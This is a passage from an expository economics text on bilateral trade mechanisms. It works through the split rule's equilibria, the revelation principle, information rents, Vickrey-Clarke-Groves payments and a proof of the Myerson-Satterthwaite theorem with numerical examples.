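Parties with very low costs expect to earn more when both sides overstate than when both are honest. A party with no cost expects 25 if both sides are honest and 28.1 if both follow the equilibrium schedule. It loses the trades with the highest-cost opponents, which would have earned it little, and collects the largest overstatement on all the others. Parties with costs below about 14.6 gain in this way. The other parties lose more than these gain, so the average party's expected profit falls from 8.3 to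 7.0. Even an enforced agreement to be honest would therefore leave some parties worse off.

After a trade fails, the parties can work out whether it was worthwhile, because the equilibrium schedule gives a different report for every cost. When parties with costs of 45 and 40 see reports of 55 and 51.7, each can calculate the other's true cost and see that they have passed up a net profit of 15. They would then want to make the trade after all. But the schedule is an equilibrium only if they expect no second chance, because a second chance would make a high report less risky.

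### When the parties misjudge each other

An equilibrium requires each party to predict the other's schedule correctly, which is difficult for people who may be playing the game for the first time. Crawford's *Efficient Mechanisms for Level-k Bilateral Trading* (2015) replaces this assumption with a model in which people reason only one or two steps ahead. A one-step party thinks the other side's offer is equally likely to fall anywhere in the range, whatever the other side's cost or value. A two-step party expects the other side to be a one-step party.

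With uniform priors, the offers that a one-step party expects have the same distribution as honest ones. It therefore reports $2c/3 + 1/3$, as the overconfident seller and buyer did at the start. If both parties do this, trade happens only one time in eight. A two-step party expects the other to exaggerate this much, so it exaggerates less. When its cost is below 2/3, it reports $2c/3 + 2/9$, which is 1/36 less than the equilibrium report. Two such parties trade about a third of the time, more often than in equilibrium, and gain more.

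Each two-step party mistakenly expects the other to overstate more than it does, and its resulting caution saves trades that a party with accurate beliefs would have put at risk. Each further step moves the reports to the other side of the equilibrium, at a third of the previous distance. The linear equilibrium is therefore a reasonable approximation for parties who reason through a few steps, but the rule's efficiency depends heavily on the first couple of steps.

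### Other equilibria of the same game

The derivation began by assuming linear schedules. Without that assumption the game has many other equilibria, and some of them are easy to construct.

The simplest equilibria have a single price, say 50. A seller whose cost is at most 50 reports 50, and a seller with a higher cost reports 100. Buyers do the same. Two parties who both report 50 trade at a payment of 50, and nobody else trades. A seller who reported 51 would lose every trade, while one who reported 49 would be paid half a unit less and gain no new trades. According to MIT OpenCourseWare, any price from 0 to $V$ can serve as the single price. The outcome is the same as if someone had posted the price in advance, although the parties are still nominally splitting a reported profit, which is always zero.

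Another equilibrium is for both parties to always report 100, whatever their costs, so that no trade ever takes place. While the other reports 100, a party could get a trade only by reporting 0, and it would then be paid nothing toward its cost.

Step-function equilibria allow a few possible payments instead of one. For example, suppose each party reports 40 if its cost is at most 30, 60 if its cost is between 30 and 60, and 100 if its cost is higher. Two parties who report 40 trade at 50. If one reports 40 and the other 60, they trade and the seller receives what it reported. If both report 60, they do not trade. A party with cost $c$ (as a fraction of $V$) expects $0.27 - 0.6c$ from reporting 40 and $0.18 - 0.3c$ from reporting 60. These are equal at a cost of 30, so a party switches from reporting 40 to reporting 60 there.

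The equilibria differ in how much they lose and also in which trades they lose:

| Equilibrium, with $V = 100$ | Chance of trade | Expected gains | Share of possible gains | Costs 30 and 40 | Costs 45 and 40 | Costs 25 and 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 28% | 14.1 | 84% | trade | no trade | no trade |
| Two steps, reports of 40 and 60 | 27% | 13.5 | 81% | trade | no trade | trade |
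| Single price of 50 | 25% | 12.5 | 75% | trade | trade | no trade |
| Single price of 20 | 16% | 8 | 48% | no trade | no trade | no trade |
| Both always report 100 | 0% | 0 | 0% | no trade | no trade | no trade |

The single price of 50 allows the trade between parties with costs of 45 and 40, which does not happen in the linear equilibrium. But it prevents a trade between a seller with a cost of 10 and a buyer with a cost of 60, which is worth twice as much.

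There are smooth equilibria besides the linear one as well. With $V = 1$, let $s(p)$ be the cost of a seller who asks $p$, and let $b(p)$ be the cost of a buyer who bids $p$. Each party must again balance a better price against lost trades, and this gives a pair of linked equations:

$$s'(p) = \frac{s(p)}{2\,(1 - p - b(p))}, \qquad b'(p) = -\frac{b(p)}{2\,(p - s(p))}.$$

These equations determine how the schedules change as $p$ changes, but not where they start. The linear equilibrium has $s = b = 3/8$ at a price of 1/2. Within limits, other starting pairs lead to other equilibria, so the equilibria form a two-parameter family. Ruijgrok (2012), in *A single-item continuous double auction game*, credits this result to Satterthwaite and Williams.

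*Equilibria of the sealed-bid mechanism for bargaining with incomplete information* (1989), by Wolfgang Leininger, Peter Linhart and Roy Radner, describes two families of equilibria for uniform priors, one with smooth functions and one with step functions, each uncountably large. Their efficiency ranges from zero to the best that any voluntary, self-financing rule can achieve, which the linear equilibrium attains. The results are similar for other independent priors.

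When a game has many equilibria, economists often discard the fragile ones, such as those that would collapse if players occasionally made small mistakes. That doesn't help much here, because all the step-function equilibria pass a standard test of this kind, trembling-hand perfection. *The Sealed-Bid Mechanism for Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, an earlier working paper by the article's three authors, reports this result. It calls the theory's predictions "extremely weak" and concludes that the theory gives no grounds for recommending the rule in practice.

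The 84.4 percent figure is therefore a prediction only if both parties expect each other to use the linear schedule. Otherwise, it is an upper limit on what the rule can achieve in equilibrium under uniform priors. The claim that the rule loses only the least profitable trades also depends on the linear equilibrium. Some worthwhile trades would still fail in other equilibria because, according to the working paper, no equilibrium of the game is efficient when a worthwhile trade and a worthless one are both possible.

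There are still reasons to focus on the linear equilibrium. It is simple, and under uniform priors no other equilibrium produces larger total gains. Ruijgrok found the same formulas in a different game, in which traders drawn at random from a large population make offers one at a time until a bid meets an ask. With uniform values, that game has no other equilibrium. The 1989 article allowed that the sealed-offer rule might be salvaged if real bargainers kept to linear strategies, and laboratory subjects in *The Sealed Bid Mechanism* behaved roughly as the linear equilibrium predicts. These points are evidence about which equilibrium people are likely to reach, but they don't follow from the definition of equilibrium.

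### Letting one side name the price

If exaggeration by both sides causes the trouble, it might seem better to let only one side exaggerate. The split rule does this when the whole reported profit goes to the buyer: the seller in effect names a price $p$, and the buyer, who reports honestly, accepts whenever its value is at least $p$. With $V = 1$ and uniform costs, the seller maximizes $(p - c_S)(1 - p)$ and asks

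$$p = \frac{1 + c_S}{2}.$$

Trade then happens when $c_S + 2c_B \le 1$, which has a probability of 1/4. The expected gains are

$$\int_0^1\int_0^{(1-c)/2}(1 - c - y)\,dy\,dc = \frac{1}{8},$$

or 75 percent of the possible gains. That is less than the 9/64 from the linear equilibrium under an even split. The result is the same if the buyer names the price.

The seller with a cost of 30 would ask 65, and the buyer with a cost of 40, to whom the item is worth 60, would refuse. They would lose a trade worth 30 that happens under the even split even when both sides overstate. Some trades that fail under the even split would succeed. For example, a seller with a cost of 70 asks 85, and a buyer with a cost of 10 accepts. But the losses can be far larger. If a seller with no cost asks 50, a buyer whose cost is just over 50 refuses, and they lose a net profit of almost 50. In the linear equilibrium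 under the even split, no failed trade is worth more than 25.

The division of the profit therefore affects the total gains, even though it leaves the combined incentive to overstate unchanged. If the seller receives a share $k$ of the reported profit and the buyer receives the rest, the same derivation gives a linear equilibrium with expected gains of

$$\frac{(1 + k)(2 - k)}{16}.$$

The expected gain from trade equals 1/8 when either side receives the whole profit and reaches its maximum of 9/64 at an even split. When both sides exaggerate equally, whether a trade survives depends only on the sum of their costs, so the least valuable trades are lost first. When one side exaggerates more, the outcome also depends on which party bears the cost, so some valuable trades are lost while others worth less go ahead. The expected gain changes little near an even split, though, and giving one side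 only a quarter of the profit still realizes 82 percent of the possible gains.

With $V = 100$, a seller who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer expects to gain 8.3 before learning its cost, and the buyer expects 4.2. Under the even split, each would expect 7.0. The seller would therefore prefer to name the price, even though the buyer loses more than twice what the seller gains.

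## What a rule must pay to make honesty worthwhile

The split rule loses worthwhile trades however it divides the profit, but the parties could arrange a trade in many other ways. They could haggle for a week, take turns making offers, or exchange several rounds of messages through a mediator. There are too many possibilities to check one by one, so economists prove that a rule with honest reports can reproduce the results of any other rule. They then work out how much profit such a rule must leave each party.

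### Turning a dishonest rule into an honest one

In a direct mechanism, each party reports its private information once, and the reports determine the outcome. Myerson and Satterthwaite describe such a mechanism for bilateral trade by two functions of the reports: the probability that the item changes hands and the expected payment from the buyer to the seller. The split rule is a direct mechanism, although it isn't incentive-compatible. Haggling isn't a direct mechanism, because the parties make offers and counter-offers instead of stating their costs.

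According to the revelation principle, for any equilibrium of any rule, there is a direct mechanism that produces the same trades and payments and in which honest reporting is an equilibrium. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credits the first version to Gibbard in 1973 and lists several researchers, including Myerson, who independently extended it to Bayesian equilibrium.

The proof starts with a seller and a buyer in an equilibrium of some bargaining game, where each has a strategy for every cost it might have. Now suppose each party instead tells a mediator its cost in confidence, and the mediator plays the game for both, using the strategies they would have used themselves. If both are honest, the outcome is the same as before. If a seller with a cost of 30 reports 50, the mediator plays as a seller with a cost of 50 would have played. The seller could have played that way in the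 original game, but it would not have gained, because its own strategy was already a best reply to the buyer's. The same reasoning applies to the buyer, so neither party can gain by lying when the other is honest.

The linear equilibrium of the split rule provides an example. With $V = 1$, each party there reports $2c/3 + 1/4$ when its cost is $c$. In the honest version the parties report their true costs and the mediator does the overstating. In terms of the buyer's value $v = V - c_B$, trade happens when

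$$v \ge c_S + \tfrac{1}{4}, \qquad \text{at a price of} \qquad \frac{c_S + v + \tfrac{1}{2}}{3}.$$

With $V = 100$, a seller with a cost of 30 and a buyer with a value of 60 trade at $(30 + 60 + 50)/3 = 46.7$, the same price as when they did the overstating themselves.

This seller has no reason to exaggerate further. Adding one unit to its report raises the price by a third of a unit in the 45 percent of cases in which it trades, for an average gain of 0.15. It also creates a 1 percent chance of losing a trade on which the seller would have earned about 15, for an average loss of 0.15. Larger overstatements lose money, and reporting 40 lowers the seller's expected profit from 10.1 to 9.6. Even the first trades lost by overstating are worth something to the seller, unlike under the split rule with an honest buyer, because this rule already excludes every trade with a net profit below 25.

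So the honest version keeps the faults of the equilibrium it copies. In Myerson's example, each cost is equally likely to be 0 or 80, and $V$ is 100. In one equilibrium, the seller always reports 80 and the buyer is honest. The equivalent honest rule does not depend on the seller's report, and trade happens at a price of 90 whenever the buyer's cost is 0. In another equilibrium, each low-cost party claims a cost of 80 with probability 0.6. The equivalent honest rule must then randomize, so that two low-cost parties trade with probability 0.64 and a low-cost party trades with a high-cost one with probability 0.4. Overall, trade happens 36 percent of the time, although it would be worthwhile 75 percent of the time.

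The reports also have to be confidential. If the seller with a cost of 30 learned that the buyer had reported 40, it would report 35, the highest figure that still allows the trade, and push the price up to 48.3. The mediator needs to know the parties' priors, because the parties' strategies depend on those priors. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) adds that the honest version of a rule need not be simple, fast or even computable.

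A rule with an honest equilibrium may also have dishonest ones. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) proves that a designer can safely consider only honest direct mechanisms in every setting if and only if the designer judges each rule by its best equilibrium. A designer who also worries about worse equilibria can sometimes do better with a rule that isn't direct. Those equilibria matter when choosing a rule for real use, and the Academy mentions work by Palfrey and Srivastava that modifies the sealed-offer game so that it has no poor equilibria. They matter less when finding the limits of what any rule could achieve, since the best equilibrium is the right one to examine for that purpose.

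### The two inequalities

In any direct mechanism, suppose that the other party is honest. Let $P(c)$ be a party's chance of trading when it reports a cost of $c$, and let $U(c)$ be its expected profit when $c$ is also its true cost. Compare a party with a low cost $L$ to one with a high cost $H$.

If the low-cost party reports $H$, it gets the same trades and payments as the high-cost party, but saves $H - L$ each time it trades. Its expected profit from imitating the high-cost party is therefore $U(H) + (H - L)P(H)$. If the high-cost party reports $L$, it gets the low-cost party's terms but bears an extra cost of $H - L$ on every trade. For neither to gain by lying, the rule must satisfy

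$$U(L) \ge U(H) + (H - L)\,P(H),$$

$$U(H) \ge U(L) - (H - L)\,P(L).$$

The first inequality fails in Myerson's example. If both sides are honest under the split rule, a party with a cost of 80 trades half the time and earns 10 when it does, so its expected profit is 5. A party with no cost that claimed a cost of 80 would expect the same 5 plus another 40, because half the time it would be compensated for a cost of 80 that it doesn't have. Its total would be 45, compared with 30 if it were honest. The second inequality holds easily, because a party with a cost of 80 that claimed to have no cost would lose 50 on average.

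Putting the two inequalities together gives

$$(H - L)\,P(H) \;\le\; U(L) - U(H) \;\le\; (H - L)\,P(L).$$

The chance of trade can't be higher at the high cost than at the low cost, because then no value of $U(L) - U(H)$ would fit between the two limits. This rules out, for instance, a rule that gives high-cost parties more trades to make up for their disadvantage. If the terms for reporting a low cost were good enough to keep low-cost parties honest, high-cost parties would want to report a low cost too.

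### The profit formula

The same pair of limits almost determines how much profit each party must make. Suppose every worthwhile trade takes place, the other party's cost is uniform between 0 and 100, and a party with a cost of 100 earns nothing. A party with a cost of 30 then trades 70 percent of the time, one with a cost of 40 trades 60 percent of the time, and so on. The party with a cost of 30 must earn between 6 and 7 more than one with a cost of 40, who must earn between 5 and 6 more than one with a cost of 50. Adding these differences in steps of 10 up to 100 shows that the party with a cost of 30 must earn between 21 and 28. Steps of 1 narrow the range to between 24.15 and 24.85, and with ever smaller steps both limits approach 24.5.

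In general, if $\bar c$ is the highest cost a party could have, then

$$U(c) = U(\bar c) + \int_c^{\bar c} P(y)\,dy.$$

Each small reduction in a party's cost raises its expected profit by that reduction times the chance of trade. Its expected profit therefore equals what it would expect if its cost were the highest possible, plus the chance of trade added up over all costs from its own up to the highest.

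This is an application of the envelope theorem, which describes how a person's best achievable payoff changes with their circumstances. Milgrom and Segal (2002), in *Envelope Theorems for Arbitrary Choice Sets*, showed that the usual formula for the rate of change holds for any set of choices, wherever that rate exists. This is useful here because the choices could be prices, reports or any other messages.

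The argument works in reverse too. Suppose the chance of trade never rises with cost and profits follow the formula. A party with cost $c$ that reports a higher cost $r$ then falls short of its honest profit by

$$\int_c^r \bigl(P(y) - P(r)\bigr)\,dy,$$

which can't be negative, since $P(y)$ is at least $P(r)$ at every cost in between. A similar calculation covers reports below the true cost. So payments that make honesty worthwhile exist for any pattern of trade in which a higher cost never improves a party's chances. Sinander (2022), in *The Converse Envelope Theorem*, extends this result to much more general outcomes and preferences. It doesn't guarantee, however, that the buyer's payment will cover what the seller has to receive.

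Once the pattern of trade is fixed, a party's expected profit is determined up to a constant, which is the profit it would expect if its cost were the highest possible. Gitmez and Takala (2015), in *Review Notes*, point out that this requires a continuous range of possible costs. If a cost could only be 0 or 80, the two inequalities would allow a range of profits for the low-cost party.

### Why low-cost parties must profit

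The integral in the formula is the information rent. A low-cost party can always claim a higher cost, and a rule can prevent this only by letting the party earn at least as much by being honest. The rent depends on how often higher-cost parties trade, because a low-cost party could imitate them. In the honest version of the linear equilibrium, for example, parties with costs above 75 never trade and earn nothing, while a party with a cost of 30 has an expected rent of 10.1.

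The rent can therefore make it expensive to trade with high-cost parties. Suppose a buyer values an item at 100, and the supplier's cost is equally likely to be 20 or 70. The supplier always accepts an offer of 70, which earns the buyer 30 but gives a low-cost supplier a rent of 50. The supplier accepts an offer of 20 only half the time, but the buyer then earns 80, or 40 on average. The buyer therefore earns more on average by offering 20, even though this loses a trade worth 30 whenever the supplier's cost is 70.

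Gitmez and Takala explain this kind of choice using what Myerson called virtual cost, which is the cost plus the rent. Buying from the high-cost supplier costs 70 and means leaving a rent of 50 with the low-cost supplier, who is just as common. The virtual cost is therefore 120, more than the item is worth. If the buyer can vary the quantity, it buys the efficient amount from a low-cost supplier and less than that from a high-cost one. When low-cost suppliers are common enough, it may buy nothing from high-cost ones.

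Governments face the same trade-off when they regulate a monopoly whose costs they cannot observe. Baron and Myerson (1982), in *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs*, derive the best policy for setting the firm's price and subsidy based on the costs it reports. The policy must ensure that the firm neither loses money nor gains by misstating its costs.

### How far the split rule falls short

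With $V = 1$ and uniform costs, an efficient rule gives a party with cost $c$ a chance of trade of $1 - c$. If no party expects a loss, honesty requires an expected profit of at least

$$U(c) \ge \int_c^1 (1 - y)\,dy = \frac{(1 - c)^2}{2}.$$

Under the split rule, an honest party facing an honest opponent expects $(1 - c)^2/4$, exactly half of this. The shortfall appears when the formula is applied to a seller with a cost of 30 under several rules, with $V = 100$ and an honest buyer:

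| Rule | Chance of trade | Expected profit needed for honesty | Expected profit from the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed payment of 45 | 55% | 8.3 | 8.3 |
| Honest version of the linear equilibrium | 45% | 10.1 | 10.1 |
| Split rule | 70% | 24.5 | 12.3 |

The profit of honest parties has to double, even though the best lie under the split rule earns $(1 - c)^2/3$, only a third more than honesty. Paying honest parties that much is not enough, because a party that overstates its cost collects the profit meant for a higher-cost party, and the increase raises that profit too. If every honest party earns a third of $(1 - c)^2$, the best lie earns three eighths of it. If the rule pays honest parties three eighths, the best lie earns two fifths. Each increase adds less to the profit from lying than the one before, but lying remains more profitable than honesty until honest parties earn one half.

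That half has a simple meaning. When a party with cost $c$ faces an opponent whose cost is uniform, the expected net profit from all their worthwhile trades is

$$\int_0^{1-c} (1 - c - y)\,dy = \frac{(1 - c)^2}{2}.$$

So each party must expect to receive the entire net profit. This result doesn't depend on the uniform prior. Whenever a trade takes place, cutting one party's cost by a unit raises the net profit by a unit, and by the profit formula that party's own expected profit must rise at the same rate as the expected net profit. The two are therefore equal at every cost, provided that a party with the highest possible cost has no worthwhile trades and earns nothing.

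The textbook chapter *Myerson-Satterthwaite Theorem* reaches the same conclusion by averaging over all the values a buyer might have. For both sides to report honestly, the buyer and the seller must each earn 1/6 on average. The expected gains from trade are only 1/6 in total, half of what the two need together.

### Paying each party the whole net profit

A party that receives all of the remaining profit under the split rule has no reason to overstate its cost, as the table of unequal shares showed. The natural next step is to give both parties all of it. The seller would then recover its reported cost plus the whole reported profit, for total receipts of

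$$r_S + (V - r_S - r_B) = V - r_B.$$

The buyer should likewise keep $V - r_S$ of the gross value, so it pays $r_S$. Neither party's price depends on its own report. These are the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments for this trade, and they apply whenever $r_S + r_B \le V$. If the reports total more than $V$, there is no trade and no payment.

With true costs of 30 and 40, the seller receives 60 and the buyer pays 30. The seller earns $60 - 30 = 30$ and the buyer earns $100 - 30 - 40 = 30$, so each makes the whole net profit. The table shows what happens if one of them misreports:

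| Seller reports | Buyer reports | Seller receives | Buyer pays | Seller earns | Buyer earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 40 | 60 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 50 |
| 50 | 40 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 10 |
| 61 | 40 | no trade | no trade | 0 | 0 |
| 30 | 60 | 40 | 30 | 10 | 30 |
| 30 | 71 | no trade | no trade | 0 | 0 |

The seller earns 30 from any report up to 60 and nothing from a higher one. The buyer earns 30 from any report up to 70. A misreport changes the other party's profit but never increases the profit of the party that makes it.

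Understating does not help either. If the buyer's cost were 80, the trade would not be worthwhile. The seller could still make it happen by reporting 20 or less, but would receive only 20 for an item that costs 30 to supply. In general, the seller wants to trade when its receipts, $V - r_B$, exceed its cost, and an honest report brings about the trade in exactly those cases. The same is true of the buyer, so honesty is a dominant strategy for both.

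The outside cost of this arrangement is the difference between what the seller receives and what the buyer pays:

$$(V - r_B) - r_S = V - r_S - r_B.$$

In the example, the deficit is 30, equal to the net profit, because the two parties together receive 60 from a trade that creates only 30. When costs are uniformly distributed and both parties report honestly, the deficit averages 16.7 per pair of parties, or 33.3 per trade that takes place.

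Clarke and Groves developed payments of this kind in the early 1970s for public goods. In the simplest version that the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes, each person pays the cost of a project minus what everyone else reports it is worth to them. Suppose a bridge costs 100 and two towns value it at 60 and 70. The first town pays 30 and the second pays 40, which leaves the builder 30 short, again equal to the net benefit. Before their work, economists generally believed that people would not reveal what a public good was worth to them, so nobody could provide it efficiently.

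### Whether honesty could cost less

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments make honesty best whatever the other party reports. Requiring only that honesty be best on average would not save money, because the profit formula uses only averages and so gives the same expected profit under the weaker requirement. A seller with a cost of 30 expects a profit of 24.5 under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, which is exactly the minimum required.

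The timing and form of the payments can vary. With $V = 1$, an outsider could pay a seller who reports $r$ a fixed amount of $(1 - r^2)/2$, whether or not the trade goes ahead. Honesty would then be the seller's best choice on average if the buyer is honest. With $V = 100$, a seller with a cost of 30 would receive 45.5 for certain. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments, the same seller trades 70 percent of the time and receives an average of 65 per trade, so the expected payment is also 45.5. Gitmez and Takala state the general result that, under standard conditions, the expected payments of any efficient, incentive-compatible rule can differ from the expected Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments only by a constant.

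The deficit also gives the parties a reason to collude. If both report a cost of zero, the seller receives 100 and the buyer pays nothing, so they earn 70 and 60 instead of 30 each, at the expense of whoever covers the deficit. Because each party gains only from the other's lie, honesty is still a dominant strategy for a party acting alone, but two parties who trust each other could agree to understate their costs.

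Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) describes a similar problem in a larger market, where a public agency buys a commodity from all its sellers and resells it to all its buyers. Each trader reports how much it would buy or sell at different prices. For each successive unit, the agency pays a seller the price that would have prevailed if that seller had supplied no more than that unit. A seller that exaggerates its costs sells fewer units and loses more revenue than it saves in costs, while one that understates them has to supply units at a loss. Vickrey noticed that traders could still help one another by misstating the parts of their reports that they didn't expect to affect their own trades.

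Vickrey called the agency's deficit the "basic drawback" of the scheme. Raising public money is itself costly, and the scheme would also favour large firms and reward mergers, so he doubted that carrying it out in full could ever be justified. He also looked for cheaper versions, but every change that saved money seemed either to need outside information about the right price or to give traders a reason to misreport again. Myerson and Satterthwaite later proved that the deficit is generally unavoidable for one buyer and one seller who trade voluntarily. An outsider might cover such a deficit, and *Second-Best Gains from Trade in Matching Markets* (2026) gives the example of a platform that subsidizes transactions.

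## The Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem

Vickrey looked for a cheaper way to get both parties to report honestly and did not find one. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that none exists for one buyer and one seller. Each party must expect a certain profit to report honestly, and under an efficient rule these two profits add up to more than the trade creates.

### The theorem and its assumptions

Let $F_S(t)$ be the probability that the seller's cost $c_S$ is at most $t$, and let $F_B(t)$ be the probability that the buyer's value $v = V - c_B$ is at most $t$. The cost lies somewhere between $a_S$ and $b_S$, and the value somewhere between $a_B$ and $b_B$. The theorem is then:

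*If the cost and the value are independent, each has positive density throughout its interval, and the two intervals overlap, then no rule for risk-neutral parties can be efficient, incentive-compatible, voluntary and free of outside money all at once.*

The proof requires independence because it compares a low-cost seller with the higher-cost seller it could imitate, and assumes that both would face the same buyers.

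Positive density means the intervals have no gaps. The seller's cost could be 30, 31 or anything in between, so a rule has to discourage tiny overstatements as well as large ones.

The overlap means that the two sides' lowest possible costs add up to less than $V$ and their highest possible costs add up to more, so the trade is sometimes worth making and sometimes not. This is true in the example, where $V = 100$ and each cost can be anything from 0 to 100. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, describes the overlap as the theorem's only assumption about the distributions, apart from independence.

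Risk-neutrality matters because two people who disliked risk could gain or lose from how a rule spread the risk between them.

Each party can decline to take part after learning its own cost, and a rule need only ensure that neither party expects to lose by taking part. Since the impossibility holds under this mild requirement, it also holds under the stricter one that nobody ever loses.

The theorem can use either strong or weak budget balance, since Liu and colleagues proved that the two allow the same patterns of trade.

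By the revelation principle, the theorem covers every way of bargaining, provided that the parties reach an equilibrium.

### The proof

Suppose that a rule makes every worthwhile trade. A seller with a cost of $y$ then trades whenever the buyer's value is above $y$, which has probability $1 - F_B(y)$. Even a seller with the highest possible cost must not expect a loss, so by the profit formula a seller with cost $c$ must expect at least

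$$\int_c^{b_S} \bigl(1 - F_B(y)\bigr)\,dy.$$

The next step is to average this over all the costs the seller might have. The chance of trade at a cost of $t$ adds to the profit of every seller whose own cost is below $t$, and such sellers make up a fraction $F_S(t)$ of the total. The seller's average profit must therefore be at least

$$\int_{a_S}^{b_S} \bigl(1 - F_B(t)\bigr)F_S(t)\,dt.$$

The buyer's side works the same way. A buyer with a value of $t$ trades whenever the seller's cost is below $t$, which has probability $F_S(t)$. That chance adds to the profit of every buyer whose value is above $t$, a fraction $1 - F_B(t)$ of the total. The buyer's average profit must be at least

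$$\int_{a_B}^{b_B} \bigl(1 - F_B(t)\bigr)F_S(t)\,dt.$$

It remains to find how much profit there is to share. If the seller's cost is 30 and the buyer's value is 60, the trade is worth 30, which is the length of the range of prices between them. A particular price $t$ lies in this range when the cost is below $t$ and the value is above it, and the probability of that is $(1 - F_B(t))F_S(t)$. Adding up over all prices gives the expected gains from trade:

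$$\int_{a_S}^{b_B} \bigl(1 - F_B(t)\bigr)F_S(t)\,dt.$$

All three integrals add up the same quantity and differ only in their limits. When the cost and the value have the same range, as in the example, the integrals are equal, so the rule requires twice as much profit as there is.

When the ranges differ, the prices in the overlap still count toward both parties' required profits, but only once toward the gains. The shortfall is therefore

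$$\int_{a_B}^{b_S} \bigl(1 - F_B(t)\bigr)F_S(t)\,dt.$$

The integrand is zero at any price too low for every seller or too high for every buyer, so only prices in the overlap matter. At any price inside the overlap, some sellers have costs below the price and some buyers have values above it, so the shortfall is positive, which proves the theorem. As McAfee puts it, the information rents together exceed the total gains from trade.

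With $V = 1$ and uniform priors, $F_S(t)$ and $F_B(t)$ both equal $t$, and the integral is

$$\int_0^1 (1 - t)\,t\,dt = \frac{1}{6}.$$

The required profits total 1/3 and the gains are 1/6, so the shortfall is 1/6. With $V = 100$, the shortfall is 16.7 per pair of parties, the same as the average deficit under Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payments. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that the minimum subsidy is the same whether the outsider pays a fixed sum or varies the subsidy with the reports.

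### What the average trade must be worth

The original proof begins with a condition on all incentive-compatible, voluntary and self-financing rules, including inefficient ones. For uniform priors the condition is easy to derive from the two costs. Let $V = 1$, and let $P(c)$ be the chance of trade for a party with cost $c$. If a party with the highest cost earns nothing, the average profit over all costs is

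$$\int_0^1\int_c^1 P(y)\,dy\,dc = \int_0^1 y\,P(y)\,dy.$$

The right-hand side is also the average cost that the party bears, counting zero when it doesn't trade. Each party must therefore be paid twice its cost on average, once to reimburse it and once to give it a reason to report honestly. A trade yields only 1, so the combined costs in the trades that take place can average at most 1/2, and the net profit per trade must average at least 1/2.

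An efficient rule can't meet this condition. When a trade is worthwhile, the two sides' combined costs average 2/3, which leaves an average net profit of only 1/3. Paying for those costs twice would take 4/3 on average, a third more than the trade yields.

With $V = 100$, a rule has to leave out enough of the less profitable trades to raise the average net profit per trade from 33.3 to at least 50. The average is exactly 50 in all the equilibria of the split rule described earlier, except the one in which nobody trades, and also when the seller makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. It is no higher than 50 in these cases because parties with the highest costs earn nothing and no money goes to outsiders.

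### From Vickrey to the theorem

Myerson and Satterthwaite credit Vickrey's 1961 article with showing that no rule for negotiating a trade can make honesty a dominant strategy, be efficient and operate without a subsidy. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Hurwicz proved a similar result in 1972 for voluntary rules in a standard exchange economy. Neither result ruled out an efficient rule under which honesty was best only on average.

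Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet found such a rule in 1979, and the economist Kenneth Arrow constructed a similar one independently. It is efficient and needs no outside money. With uniform costs and $V = 1$, one version has the buyer pay the seller

$$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{(1 - r_B)^2 - r_S^2}{2},$$

whether or not the item changes hands. The item changes hands when $r_S + r_B \le 1$.

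To see why the seller reports honestly, suppose it raises its report from $r$ by a small amount $\delta$. Its expected receipts fall by about $r\delta$. It also loses the trade with probability $\delta$, which lowers its expected cost by $c\delta$. These effects cancel when $r = c$, so an honest report is best. The same reasoning applies to the buyer.

However, some parties would rather not take part. A party with cost $c$ expects to earn $(1-c)^2/2 - 1/12$. With $V = 100$, a party with a cost of 30 expects to earn 16.2, but a party with a cost of 80 expects to lose 6.3. Anyone with a cost above about 59 expects a loss. If both costs are 80, there is no trade, yet the seller has to pay the buyer 5. In effect, each party receives the expected profit needed to make it report honestly and then pays a fee of 8.3, and the two fees cover the 16.7 shortfall.

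Also in 1979, Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin came closer to the final theorem by showing that, for a broad class of public-goods problems, efficiency and voluntary participation may be incompatible even when honesty only has to be the best choice on average. As Myerson and Satterthwaite explain, that proof assumes that the efficient amount of the public good changes smoothly with people's preferences. But in the sale of a single item, the efficient decision switches abruptly from trade to no trade as the seller's cost rises past the buyer's value.

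The 1983 theorem therefore ruled out the remaining possibility for the simplest kind of trade. The budget can be balanced if honesty only has to be the best choice on average, rather than a dominant strategy, but not if people can also decline to take part after learning their costs. The theorem also gives the exact size of the budget shortfall.

### When every possible trade is worthwhile

If the seller's highest possible cost is no greater than the buyer's lowest possible value, the intervals don't overlap and a fixed price can secure every worthwhile trade. Suppose $V = 100$ and each cost is at most 40. The buyer's value is then at least 60, so both parties always accept a fixed price of 50.

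The following table applies the proof's calculation to costs spread evenly between zero and various upper limits, with $V = 100$:

| Highest possible cost | Chance that trade is worthwhile | Expected gains | Profit required | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100% | 60 | 40 | none |
| 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | none |
| 51 | 99.9% | 49.0 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 60 | 94% | 40.4 | 54.1 | 13.7 |
| 75 | 78% | 28.7 | 49.1 | 20.4 |
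| 100 | 50% | 16.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |

When costs are at most 40 and values are at least 60, the parties have 20 more than they need to make honest reporting worthwhile. They can divide this amount by choosing any price from 40 to 60. When the limit on costs is 50, only a price of exactly 50 suits everyone. When the limit is 51, only about one pair in 1,300 has no worthwhile trade, but that is enough to rule out an efficient rule.

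When the priors have no gaps, an efficient, voluntary and balanced rule exists only if there is a price at which every possible seller and buyer would agree to trade. A more complicated rule therefore cannot succeed where a fixed price fails. Kunimoto and Zhang (2020) cite this result, by Fieseler, Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, in *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values*. The result also holds when one party's information affects what the item is worth to the other, as when a seller knows the quality of the goods.

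### When only a few costs are possible

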